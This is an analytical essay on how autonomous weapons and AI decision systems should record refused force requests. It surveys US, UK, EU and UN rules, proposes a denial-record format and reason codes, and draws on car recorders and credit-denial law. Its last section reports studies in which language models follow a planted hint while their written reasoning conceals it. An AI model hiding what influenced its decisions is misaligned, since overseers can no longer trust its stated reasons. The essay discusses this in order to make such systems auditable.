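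The duty to investigate rarely applies to a refused strike. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of committing or ordering grave breaches, the most serious violations, and customary law requires states to investigate war crimes in general. But under Article 85(3) of Additional Protocol I, an attack on civilians is a grave breach only if it causes death or serious injury, and a refused strike causes neither. The duty could still apply if the refused strike was an attempted war crime, but investigations usually begin with an allegation, and people cannot make one about a strike they never heard of.

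None of these treaty rules obliges a force to record a strike it did not carry out. Such a duty would have to come from national policy or new law.

### American policy and the GAO review

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, which date from February 2020. One principle is that AI should be "traceable", meaning that the relevant personnel must understand how it works and how developers built it, with methods, data sources and documentation that they can audit. A development team could satisfy this with a good account of how it trained and tested a drone's classifier. The definition does not require the drone to store its individual decisions, so the directive leaves each program to decide whether to log refusals.

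The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026, examines how far such principles reach real projects. The auditors surveyed ten AI projects and compared them with six "Responsible AI" tenets from a May 2021 memorandum, which a 2022 plan had broken down into 64 tasks. The tenets have limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in a report carried by KJZZ that they come from a memo, not a department instruction.

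EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials on seven projects said monitoring would continue after deployment, while officials on the other three did not know. For four projects, officials said that none of the requirements matched the tenets. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which put speed first.

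Even the seven positive answers give little information about refusals. Someone can monitor outputs on a screen without storing them, and if the software leaves a vehicle off a list, there is no output to monitor. A survey about denial records would need questions on whether the system stores the requests it refuses and whether anyone reads them.

The office that oversees the tenets is also short of staff. Military Times reports that its Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and act on staffing. The Pentagon agreed, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October. Outsiders therefore cannot infer from the word "traceable"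 that a log of refusals exists. A particular weapon may still have one, since engineers may well keep detailed logs for their own purposes.

The January strategy may make such logs more important. According to the GAO's summary, Responsible AI now means using models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. If suppliers' limits disappear, stopping an attack would depend more on the limits the commander sets, and only records would show how well those work.

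### British and European rules

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on "dependable" AI, in November 2024. The directive relies largely on senior officers responsible for AI in each defence organisation, assessments of ethical risk, and documentation over the life of a system. These documents could help an investigator find out who accepted the risk that a drone might refuse to use force too often. The investigator could not use them to reconstruct a particular refusal unless the system also stored its events.

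The European Union's AI Act has detailed logging rules, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 12 requires civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and users to keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months.

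Even if the Act were used as a model for weapons, its minimum requirements for log contents would not cover refusals. They apply only to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the people who verified the results, and the input data that led to a match. The list omits input that led to no match. If a system fails to recognize a wanted man, these requirements do not compel the log to include his image, although the general duty to record events relevant to risk might cover the error.

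Privacy is a good reason not to log every non-match, since the log would store the face of everyone who walked past. Logging every civilian vehicle that a drone dismisses would raise the same problem. The privacy argument is weaker for refused force requests, because they are far rarer and someone has already proposed attacking the person or object.

Some military users may get a logging function anyway. If a company sells the same recognition system to an army and for a high-risk civilian use, the civilian sale brings the product under the Act. The company must then build in logging, though the Act does not require the army to turn it on.

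### The UN text without traceability

In September 2026, a UN group of government experts finished three years of work on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. An earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), recorded only provisional agreement, and no part was settled until all of it was. The group then adopted a final report by consensus, as a meeting transcript confirms (United Nations, 2026). The UN disarmament office lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

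The final text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but it no longer refers to explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch, which favours a binding treaty, accuses Russia and the United States, among others, of weakening the text, but does not say which government asked for this deletion.

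The deletion does not prevent any state from keeping logs. Supporters could still argue that the remaining words imply a duty to log, because nobody can exercise judgment over a system whose decisions leave no trace. Other governments would resist this. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards.

In November the treaty's review conference gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, the Turkish outlet Anews reports. Delegates could restore the word "traceability" in that time. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so the United States, Russia or Israel could each keep it out. All three opposed the push for binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

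### The HALO Act

The American bill comes closer than the UN text to requiring denial records, although it never mentions refusals. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it as S. 4697 on 8 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Armed Services. The published text records no later step, and the bill will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it before ending in January 2027.

The U.S. Senate text would require each autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that uses AI in targeting to keep records of target selection data, decision logic and human actions, in enough detail "to enable post-engagement review of compliance". Whether a refusal must be recorded depends on what counts as an engagement, which the text does not define. Another clause requires a weapon to "terminate the engagement" if it cannot finish within its limits, so an engagement can evidently begin and end without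 a shot. On that reading, a drone that breaks off its attack run must leave a record. A refusal during the assessment, before any attack begins, probably need not be recorded, and a vehicle that never reaches the target list almost certainly need not be.

Directive 3000.09 lets a weapon obtain operator input and continue, but the bill would require it to stop until the operator and commander have evaluated the case, with an "assessment of deficiencies and recommendations for changes". A written evaluation would be more informative than most denial records. But this would be excessive for a drone that stopped because smoke drifted across a road, and busy units might avoid the work by calling such stops "holds".

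The bill is clearer about escalation. A commander would have to conduct an independent review before a weapon used force against a target nobody had authorised, or materially expanded its target set or area. The records must include the commander's actions, so they should show the outcome of that review.

A separate part of the bill, on the review before a weapon enters service, would require two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to verify that the weapon's interfaces provide "secure logging to enable traceability". The bill exempts several kinds of weapon from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons that cannot operate autonomously and many supervised defensive systems. Exempt weapons would still have to keep records, but this review would not check beforehand that they can. Yet semi-autonomous weapons are likely to produce many of the overrides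 that a reviewer would want to examine.

A further provision would create a central repository of incidents, failures and unintended behaviours. It might include wrongful refusals as unintended behaviour, but it would not include correct ones. Reviewers could then see some of the errors but not the total number of refusals, so they could not calculate an error rate.

The bill has two other weaknesses. It gives the Pentagon's chief AI officer the task of turning the ethical principles into "concrete, testable requirements", but that officer's Responsible AI Division is understaffed. It also covers weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets without defining "weapon system", so the supplier of a product such as Maven could argue that software which only recommends targets is not one.

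A revised bill could close most of these gaps by requiring records that allow review of every force request, including those that the system or a person stopped, and by covering decision-support software as well as weapons.

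## What a denial record should contain

No public rule lists the fields of a denial record for a weapon. The closest thing to a list is in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US Office of Naval Research. It contains 565 questions about autonomous systems that a buyer could rewrite as contract requirements. The logging questions cover the commands a system receives, the accountable operator and commander, algorithm versions, lost signals, and decisions by the system and its operators. Other questions cover whether the system can decline an instruction that breaks its programmed rules, give the operator a reason and accept an override. None of the logging questions specifically covers storing that reason.

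The proposed record below draws partly on those questions and describes an invented case. An operator sends a drone against a parked truck. The software identifies the truck as military with a confidence of 0.91, above the required minimum of 0.90. But it estimates that four civilians are nearby, and the limit is two. The software refuses, escalates the request to an officer, gets no answer within 40 seconds and holds fire.

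### The machine's part of the record

| Field | Entry (invented case) | Later question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request | No. 2291; no earlier request against this truck | Is this a new request or a revised one? |
| Origin | Targeting software listed the truck; operator K12 requested the strike under mission order 14 | Who or what proposed force, and for what purpose? |
| Activation | Operator K12, 09:05:00 | Who put the drone into use with these limits? |
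| Time | Request 09:41:07; assessment complete 09:41:09 (UTC) | In what order did things happen? |
| Clock | Satellite time, last synchronised 09:41:00, error below 0.1 seconds | How far can a reviewer trust that order? |
| Versions | Classifier 5.2; target profile 31; rule set 12; map of 3 May; no waivers | Which software, rules and target data produced the result? |
| Inputs | Thermal video, 09:40:52 to 09:41:09, file 7730; clear weather; no reports from the ground | What did the assessment rest on? |
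| Identification | Military truck, 0.91 (average over the video); required 0.90; met | Was it the right target, and by what margin? |
| Civilians | 4 within 60 metres, range 3 to 6; limit 2; not met | Who was at risk, and how sure was the estimate? |
| Limit not met | Rule 7, civilians near the target; set by the brigade commander | Which rule stopped the attack, and who chose it? |
| Outcome | Refusal 09:41:09; escalation 09:41:10 | What did the system decide? |
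| What happened next | Held fire pending an officer's decision; truck drove off 09:49:30; request closed without a shot | Did the refusal stand? |

The origin entry records both the software, so that reviewers don't mistake the strike for an entirely human idea, and the operator's code, so that they know who adopted the software's suggestion. US Central Command admitted to Airwars that it could not tell whether AI had contributed to a particular strike, which is the kind of uncertainty that a missing origin entry causes.

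A clock error of a second or two could hide whether an officer's "no" reached the drone before or after a shot, though it makes little difference when measuring a 40-second wait. The record should include the time of the last clock synchronisation because jamming can cut a drone off from satellite time, and its own clock then drifts.

A denial record should include version numbers because investigators may need them long after the event. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate a complaint that arrives months later, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live, how engineers had configured it, who approved the deployment and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. According to the paper, this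 information is in practice often scattered across configuration files, software logs and email threads.

The audit trail should include waivers, which are permissions to depart from a normal requirement. For example, a commander might raise the limit on civilians near a target from two to five for one afternoon. If the record omits that waiver, a strike that afternoon with four civilians nearby looks like a malfunction or a crime. Recording the number of the rule set in force is also useless unless someone has kept the text of that rule set.

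The inputs field should cover the conditions as well as the sensor. Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven's vision software, and that its accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain where weather abruptly changes the landscape. A score of 0.91 therefore means a 91 per cent chance of being right only if tests have shown that the software is right about 91 times in 100 when it gives that score in conditions like those of the day. The note "no reports from the ground" lets a reviewer see that the software had no such reports, even if a patrol had counted the civilians at 09:30 and its report was stuck in somebody's inbox.

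The entry also has to specify whether 0.91 is an average or a maximum, since either method could produce that figure. Suppose the software gives civilian lorries of a certain type an average score of 0.85, and individual scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. One look at such a lorry has about a 5 per cent chance of scoring above 0.90. If the drone takes ten independent looks and keeps the highest score, the chance rises to 39 per cent.

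The range around the civilian estimate affects whether the event is labeled a refusal or an abstention. Here the range was three to six, entirely above the limit of two, so the event was a refusal. With a range of one to six, it could have been an abstention. An estimate of 4 recorded without its range would not distinguish the two cases.

The record also includes the identification check, even though the truck passed it. An officer who accepts the risk to four civilians is relying on an identification that cleared its threshold by only 0.01, and a log of failed checks alone would omit that margin. Software that stops at the first failure should mark the remaining checks "not run", because a reviewer may otherwise read a missing entry as a pass.

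The system cannot fill in the last row when it first creates the record. A refusal that stands until the truck leaves begins with the same entries as one that an officer overrides after eight minutes. The system should therefore add each later event as a new entry under the same request number and leave the earlier entries unchanged.

### The human part of an escalation

If an escalation is logged only as "no answer", the network may have failed, nobody may have been at the station, or the officer may have been unable to decide. The denial record needs separate escalation fields to distinguish these cases.

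| Field | Entry (invented case) | Later question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person asked | Duty officer R4, who has authority over rule 7 | Could this person have said yes? |
| Material shown | Text of rule 7; civilian estimate with range; identification score; one still image from 09:41:08 | What could the officer have known? |
| Delivery | Sent 09:41:10; on screen 09:41:12 | Did the request arrive? |
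| Opened | No | Did anyone look at it? |
| Workload | Three other requests waiting at the same console | Was the officer free to answer? |
| Time allowed | 40 seconds from display | Was the deadline realistic? |
| Time taken and answer | No answer by 09:41:52 | Did a person decide anything? |
| Default | Hold fire, under rule set 12 | What did silence lead to, and who chose that? |

The record should show what the officer saw on the screen. An officer who sees "4 civilians, limit 2" knows more than one who sees an amber triangle, although either display might support the claim that a human reviewed the case. Logging the displayed values and the layout's version number is enough to reconstruct the screen later without a recording, provided the supplier keeps the old layouts.

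The workload entry is less common in proposals for logging. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a system can monitor an operator's attention and mental load, detect complacency, and judge when a query would be an inappropriate interruption. Those requirements are ambitious, but counting the requests already waiting takes one line of code and gives a reviewer much of the same information. If R4 had three other requests to handle in the same 40 seconds, she had an average of ten seconds per request.

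The record should state when the deadline started counting. R4 had 40 seconds from the moment the request appeared. If the system had counted from when the request was sent, she would have had 38, and on a poor link the delay could take up most of the time allowed. The record should also show the time allowed next to the time taken, which helps reveal deadlines that are too short to meet. If officers who respond take 35 seconds, and half of all requests expire at 40, the deadline is probably too short.

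Review times have already been disputed in a real war. Lavender is software that Israel reportedly used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas. Airwars reports that Lavender had at one stage marked 37,000 potential targets. An intelligence source who reviewed its recommendations claimed to spend 20 seconds on each target and to add nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". When the claims appeared in April 2024, the Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

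The two accounts imply different logs. If analysts examined each target independently, review times should vary with the difficulty of the case, and the log should show analysts opening other intelligence before they answered. If they were approving a list without examining each target, most reviews would be similarly short and nearly all would end in approval. No such log is public, so outsiders can only weigh one anonymous person's description of his own work against an official denial.

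Short reviews would be tempting at this scale. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews would take one analyst about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At five minutes each, they would take more than 3,000 hours. An army that wants many targets quickly must add analysts or shorten the reviews, and without a record of review times, nobody outside the unit can tell which it did.

Review time is still a crude measure. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a missile launcher stands in an empty field, and an officer may spend eight minutes of a ten-minute review on something else. If commanders start to judge officers by their review times, officers will learn to leave the review window open longer before they click. A list of what the officer opened is harder to fake, though it subjects soldiers to closer surveillance than many would accept. Review times are most useful when collected for a whole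 unit over several weeks. A median of 20 seconds and an approval rate of 99 per cent would then justify a closer look, but would not prove that any particular approval was careless.

### The truck record with three entries removed

A denial record should show the request's origin, including what listed the target and which operator requested force. Suppose a reviewer finds 20 refusals in a month, all involving trucks near civilians. Without the origin entries, the reviewer can't tell whether the requests share a source or an operator. If the same software listed all 20 trucks, the fault may lie in its target profile. If different sources listed the trucks but one operator made every request, the remedy is to retrain or replace that operator.

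If the record includes the origin but omits the rule-set version, the reviewer can see a mismatch but cannot explain it. The brigade's orders show that the commander had raised the civilian limit to five at 09:00, yet the drone applied a limit of two at 09:41. The drone may have been flying with old rules, somebody may have edited the limit on board, or the software may have misread the new rules. An entry of "rule set 12" would let the reviewer check the archived text and narrow down these explanations.

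The third missing entry is the time the request appeared on R4's screen. The record shows that the drone sent a request at 09:41:10 and that the request expired unopened, but the reviewer cannot tell whether R4 ignored it or never received it. R4's superiors might discipline her for a failed radio relay, and she would have no evidence to defend herself.

### The recorder in self-driving cars

Car makers already build recorders for machines that hand decisions to people. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a car on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. The original version took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties. The rules do not apply to weapons, but a duty officer, like a driver, may not respond when the system hands over a decision.

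When the car can no longer handle the driving situation, it escalates by issuing a "transition demand", which asks the driver to take over. The car keeps driving while it waits, and within four seconds it must intensify the warning, normally with a vibration. If the driver still has not taken over, the car may begin an emergency stop procedure called the "minimum risk manoeuvre". It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand began, unless a severe failure forces it to act at once.

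The recorder in an automated car must log the demand that the driver take over, with one of eight reasons, such as a planned motorway exit, a system failure or an unbuckled driver's seat belt. It stores the date, the time (to the nearest second, accurate to within one second) and a means of identifying the software version. If the driver takes over, it logs whether they used a switch, the steering wheel or a pedal, and if nobody does, it logs the start of the stop procedure. A reviewer can use the times of the demand and the takeover to calculate how long the driver took.

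Of the items in the truck record, the minimum entries cover the time, the version, the reason, the answer and the default. They omit what the sensors detected, how certain the software was and who was driving. They also omit what the driver saw, but most of that can be known from the regulation, which specifies the warnings. If every escalation used one standard display, an army could save space in the same way by leaving the display out of each record.

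Two smaller provisions of the United Nations regulation come closer to refusal. The car may reduce or suppress a driver's input if it would create an imminent risk of collision, and the recorder must log each time this happens. The equivalent for a weapon would be a logged refusal of a human instruction. The recorder must also log every lane change that the car starts and then abandons. It has to store the start and end of an ordinary lane change only if something notable follows, such as a collision within 30 seconds. The regulation therefore requires more consistent logging of abandoned lane changes than of completed ones, whereas air strikes are usually logged more consistently when they are carried out than when they are called off.

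The system also cannot be switched on unless the recorder works, and if the recorder fails during the journey, the car must immediately issue a transition demand. Applied to weapons, this rule would stop an army from flying a drone with its recorder disabled and then claiming the missing records were an accident. The rule suits a drone hunting parked trucks, because the attack can usually wait, but it would be dangerous for a ship's defensive gun, where a faulty memory card could leave the crew without protection from an incoming missile. A sensible version would exempt such guns and require the crew to report the fault as soon as the attack is over.

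In 2022, a UN working party agreed that the car recorder's primary goal was to monitor safety and show when the automated system was in control, though the data could also be used to determine liability, according to minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a later summary from the British transport research firm TRL, describes how investigators can use the data to find out who was responsible for driving at the time of an incident and whether the car followed its fallback procedure. They can also use entries on lighting, signalling and braking to work out how the car interacted with other road users. A sparse log is enough for the first two uses. A reviewer of the truck case would also want to know whether there were four civilians, and the car's recorder has no entry comparable to the civilian count.

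Rules for cars are moving towards fuller records. UN News (2026) reports that new UN regulations for automated driving will require vehicles to store safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it.

### Rejected plans and general standards

Developers of AI agents, software that carries out tasks through other programs, must also choose what to log when an agent decides against an action. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) address this in a report on managing the risks of such agents, a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which is a statement of research priorities. They advise developers to log an agent's inputs, its calls to other software, the results and its "reasoning traces", which include rejected plans and the influence of any information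 the agent looked up.

This guidance is for civilian software and is not binding. It also covers more than refusals, because an agent may reject a plan merely for being slow, and a drone that discards 39 of 40 possible release points has not refused anything. The part useful for a denial record is the set of alternatives that the software ruled out because of a limit on force. In the truck case, these might include waiting for the civilians to leave or using a smaller weapon.

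A language model's reasoning trace may be worth keeping as a lead, but it should not replace the measured values in a denial record. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) separates explanations that somebody can test from accounts that merely rationalise an outcome afterwards. A model could write "I declined because civilians were present" whatever caused it to decline. An analyst can test an entry such as "Estimate 4, limit 2" by counting the people in the video and looking up the rule.

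*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter form of refusal logging for cybersecurity at banks. Each task carries a fixed set of permissions, which the software checks at eight points, for example before it retrieves a document or calls another program. Whenever a check fails, the software logs the denial and the condition that was violated. A task that arrives without any permissions fails automatically. The developers do not claim to have proved the design in live use, but it shows that recording every denial with its reason is an ordinary engineering requirement.

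Two general standards could help a military buyer, though neither replaces a list of log fields for weapons. IEEE 7001 (2021) defines separate levels of transparency in autonomous systems for different groups, including accident investigators. A contract could require a particular level for investigators and add the fields specific to force. ISO/IEC 24970 deals directly with logging by AI systems. It was still a draft in 2025 and its current status is unconfirmed, so a contract that cites it should name the exact edition.

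### Minimal and full records

The car recorder is close to the smallest record that is still useful. In contrast, Stumborg and colleagues' questions cover metadata on every object the system senses, the actions of friendly forces, enemies and civilians, the condition of critical internal systems, and data passing between subsystems. A log on that scale could help investigators answer questions nobody anticipated. If they later found that the four "civilians" were statues, only stored imagery would show how the software made the mistake.

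The simplest objection to sending everything is bandwidth. Assume that the text of the truck record takes up three kilobytes and the drone's video runs at four megabits per second. The minute of video from 09:40:52 to 09:41:52 is then 30 megabytes, 10,000 times the size of the text. Over a jammed link that carries ten kilobits per second, the text takes about two and a half seconds to send and the video nearly seven hours. If the drone tries to send both, it may be shot down before either gets through.

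The privacy objection concerns the people standing near the truck. The text gives only their number, but the video may show their faces, their homes and whom they were visiting. Fatouros and colleagues limit this exposure by storing references to sensitive evidence instead of copies where they can. The entry "file 7730" works the same way, so many people can read the record without seeing the video. Under the United Nations car regulation, where national law requires it, data retrieved after a crash must omit the date, the time and anything that identifies the owner, and give only the interval between each event and the one that triggered the crash recorder. A training school could study the 40-second silence in that form without learning where or when it happened, but an investigator could not match the record to a complaint.

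The objection specific to war is that the enemy may capture the record. If the drone comes down in enemy territory with a readable copy of the truck record, the enemy learns that three civilians within 60 metres will stop an attack and that an escalation might go unanswered for 40 seconds. It could then park its trucks near civilians. Bengio and colleagues, citing Google's approach to securing agents, point out that logs become a target for attackers because they can contain sensitive inputs and parameters. The drone's copy could give only "rule 7, set 12", with the numbers kept at headquarters, and use codes in place of officers' names. The software still needs the limits on board to apply them, but encrypted working memory that is lost when the power fails is harder to exploit than a readable log. However, the record becomes unintelligible if headquarters loses the key.

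These objections apply mainly to imagery and readable limits, and a layered record deals with most of them. The drone sends the text immediately in coded form, so the text survives if the aircraft is lost. The video stays on board or at a ground station, and the text refers to it. Staff retrieve the video only if someone overrides the refusal or complains, or if the case comes up in a random sample.

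The seven-second window from the car proposal is a reasonable starting point for how much imagery to mark for safekeeping, but one window would be too short here. Around the refusal at 09:41:09, it would run from 09:41:02 to 09:41:16, which covers the request's arrival on R4's screen but not its expiry. A second window around 09:41:52 would show whether the civilians were still beside the truck when the drone settled into its hold.

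One serious weakness of the layered record is that the text can outlast the files it refers to. If a ground station overwrites file 7730 after a week, the text still shows an estimate of four civilians, but nobody can check it. The text and the files therefore need the same retention period, at least for any refusal that somebody overrode or challenged.

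## Reason codes

A reason code is a short label, chosen from a fixed list, for the rule or condition that produced an outcome. It is a standard version of entries like "Rule 7, civilians near the target", the limit that stopped the attack in the truck record. Codes let a reviewer count a year's refusals near protected sites without reading every record, and compare units whose operators would describe the same event in different words.

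A reason code records the basis for the software's decision, which is distinct from the cause of the outcome. Suppose an analyst later finds that the four "civilians" beside the truck were statues. A classification error caused the refusal, but the code is still correct because the software did stop the attack over its civilian count. The code also differs from the rule applied, which is the full text of rule 7 in rule set 12. A justification is an account that somebody writes afterwards, such as a commander's statement that the unit held fire to spare families, and it may be sincere but wrong about what happened. Staff should therefore add causes and justifications as later entries and leave the original code unchanged.

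### A proposed list

No military appears to have published a list of reason codes for refused force requests. The list below is a proposal, short enough for an operator to learn.

| Group | Code | Meaning | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | I1 | Object identified as outside the authorised targets | Refusal |
| Identity | I2 | Identification score below the required minimum | Abstention |
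| Civilians | C1 | Civilians near the target exceed the limit | Refusal |
| Protected site | P1 | Protected site within the minimum distance | Refusal |
| Area or time | L1 | Target outside the permitted area | Refusal |
| Area or time | L2 | Request outside the permitted hours | Refusal |
| Authority | A1 | Orders reserve the decision for someone more senior | Escalation |
| Authority | A2 | No answer before the deadline | Expired escalation |
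| Data quality | D1 | A required measurement is missing | Abstention |
| Data quality | D2 | The error range of a measurement crosses the limit | Abstention |
| Data quality | D3 | Map, target data or rule set out of date | Abstention |
| Technical fault | T1 | The weapon could not act | Technical inability |
| Human veto | H1 | A person stopped the request | Veto |
| Language model | M1 | A model declined and no explicit rule failed | Refusal |
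| Other | X1 | None of the above | Any |

Technical faults and vetoes do not need a denial record, but the list includes them so that every force request that ends without a shot has a code. H1 shows who stopped the request but not why, so that person should add a second code or a few words to explain.

Five design rules make the list usable:

1. Each failed test gets exactly one code. If smoke hides the clinic, the code is D1 with a pointer to the clinic rule, not P1, because nobody measured the distance.
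2. A request that fails several tests gets several codes.
3. The system marks one code as decisive, using an order of priority that the commander approved beforehand.
4. Each code points to a numbered rule and its version ("C1, rule 7, set 12"). Otherwise a rise in C1 refusals could mean more civilians or merely a stricter limit. T1 points to the fault log and M1 to the model's version.
5. The system does not accept "other" without free text.

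### Two failed tests

Suppose four civilians are beside the truck, where the limit is two, and the truck is 150 metres from a clinic, where the minimum is 200. The record should list both C1 and P1. Neither code is decisive in the sense that the attack would have gone ahead without it, because the other would still have stopped the attack. Treating the first failed test as decisive doesn't solve this, because which test fails first depends on the order in which a programmer arranged the checks.

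A more useful convention is to mark as decisive the limit that only the most senior person can waive. If a duty officer can waive the civilian limit (C1) but only the brigade commander can waive the clinic rule (P1), P1 is decisive and any escalation has to go to the commander. An operator who saw only C1 might wait for the civilians to leave, ask again and get a second refusal. Reviewers should count all the codes, not just the decisive ones. If every truck near the clinic that month also had civilians beside it, a count of decisive codes would show no refusals under rule 7.

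In another case the truck is alone, again 150 metres from the clinic, and the software identifies it as military with a score of 0.86, below the minimum of 0.90. Software that checks identification first stops there and records I2, so the event looks like a sensor problem. If the drone leaves, the clinic never appears in the record, and a commander cannot see that an operator keeps proposing strikes beside it.

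The remedy is to run every test even after one has failed, and to rank a confirmed violation above uncertainty. The clinic rule applies whatever the truck turns out to be, so the system logs a refusal with P1 as the decisive code and I2 as the second. This does not work for rules that depend on identity, because at 0.86 the software may not be able to tell whether a rule about ambulances applies. A defensive gun with seconds to act can hold fire and then run the remaining tests.

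### How American lenders explain a refusal

The best-documented civilian precedent is the list of reasons that US lenders use when they refuse credit. The reasons are meant to help applicants by telling them what the problem was, such as a recent change of job, and not only that they fell short of a lender's standards, according to the legislative history of a 1976 amendment to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

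Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state its principal reasons specifically. A lender may not just cite its internal policies or a failed credit score, according to the text quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*. The regulation's sample forms, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, include a checklist of 23 reasons, such as "Bankruptcy" and "Length of residence", plus "Other, specify". A lender whose real reason is missing from the checklist may not tick the closest one. For instance, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

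*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, requires a lender's reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered and to include every principal one. More than four reasons, however, are unlikely to help the applicant. If an application passes an automatic score but a loan officer then turns it down, the reasons must come from the officer's review. By the same logic, when software approves a strike and an officer vetoes it, the record needs the officer's reason, not the software's lowest score.

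The commentary also covers a case similar to that of the truck with the low identification score. If an application lacks some information but contains enough for a decision, the lender may not give "incomplete" as the reason for refusing it. Similarly, low confidence should not be logged as the decisive code when the data already show a violation.

When a credit score combines many factors, the lender has to work out which mattered most. One method compares the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose they averaged 40 points for length of employment and 30 for length of residence, and the refused applicant has 15 and 25. Employment ranks first, with a shortfall of 25 points against 5 for residence. But the commentary also allows a comparison with all applicants. If their averages are 42 and 62, residence ranks first, with a shortfall of 37 against 27.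 A weapon that combined many factors into one score would have the same problem, so its records should name the method used to select the reason code.

Complex models make vague codes more tempting. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) bars lenders from using complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders using AI may not rely on the official form's checklist when its reasons do not accurately or specifically identify why they refused credit. Industry lawyers objected in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) that the form's descriptions are "fairly broad, generic" and that the agency's examples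 demanded far more detail. They had a point, since a lender could reasonably take the form as a guide to how specific it had to be.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* page still listed them as withdrawn in mid-2026. The notice described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025). The regulation and its commentary remain in force. A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 amended Regulation B, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the statement of reasons. Lenders must therefore still give specific and accurate reasons, but no current guidance states that using a complex model does not excuse them from this duty. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new Circular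 2026-03 on this point, but this is unconfirmed and he may have confused it with the 2022 circular.

### Reasons stated by a language model

Some systems, such as the ethical governor, take the reason code from the rule that failed. This code can be wrong if the inputs are false or a programmer linked the rule to the wrong code. Testers can look for both faults by running cases with known answers.

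A language model's stated reason for refusing is itself generated text, so it may not describe what led to the refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that when models did not comply with harmful requests, they cited ethics in 70 per cent of cases, a policy in 6 per cent and a lack of ability in 1 per cent, and gave no reason in 23 per cent. A reason code has to point to a numbered rule, and few of these refusals would supply one.

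Developers still have reasons to log a model's written explanations. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal study, argues that using fully opaque AI in weapons could violate the law of armed conflict, and a written explanation makes a model look less opaque. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) proposes an audit trail for AI agents that includes the "reasoning chain" to show why an agent acted. Recent experiments give some idea of how far to trust such a record.

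One kind of experiment adds a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that a professor favours answer B. If the model then picks B, researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in tests from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. These models mentioned the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of such cases, depending on the model.

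These models write out their working before they answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the working with the answer text in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the hinted wrong answer. Words related to the hint appeared only in the working in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 per cent and in neither in 11.8 per cent. None of the 819 answers from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, contained such words. A log that stored only final answers would therefore omit most signs of influence. The figures are approximate because Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which misses paraphrases and can count words used for some other purpose. Some models might also have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint.

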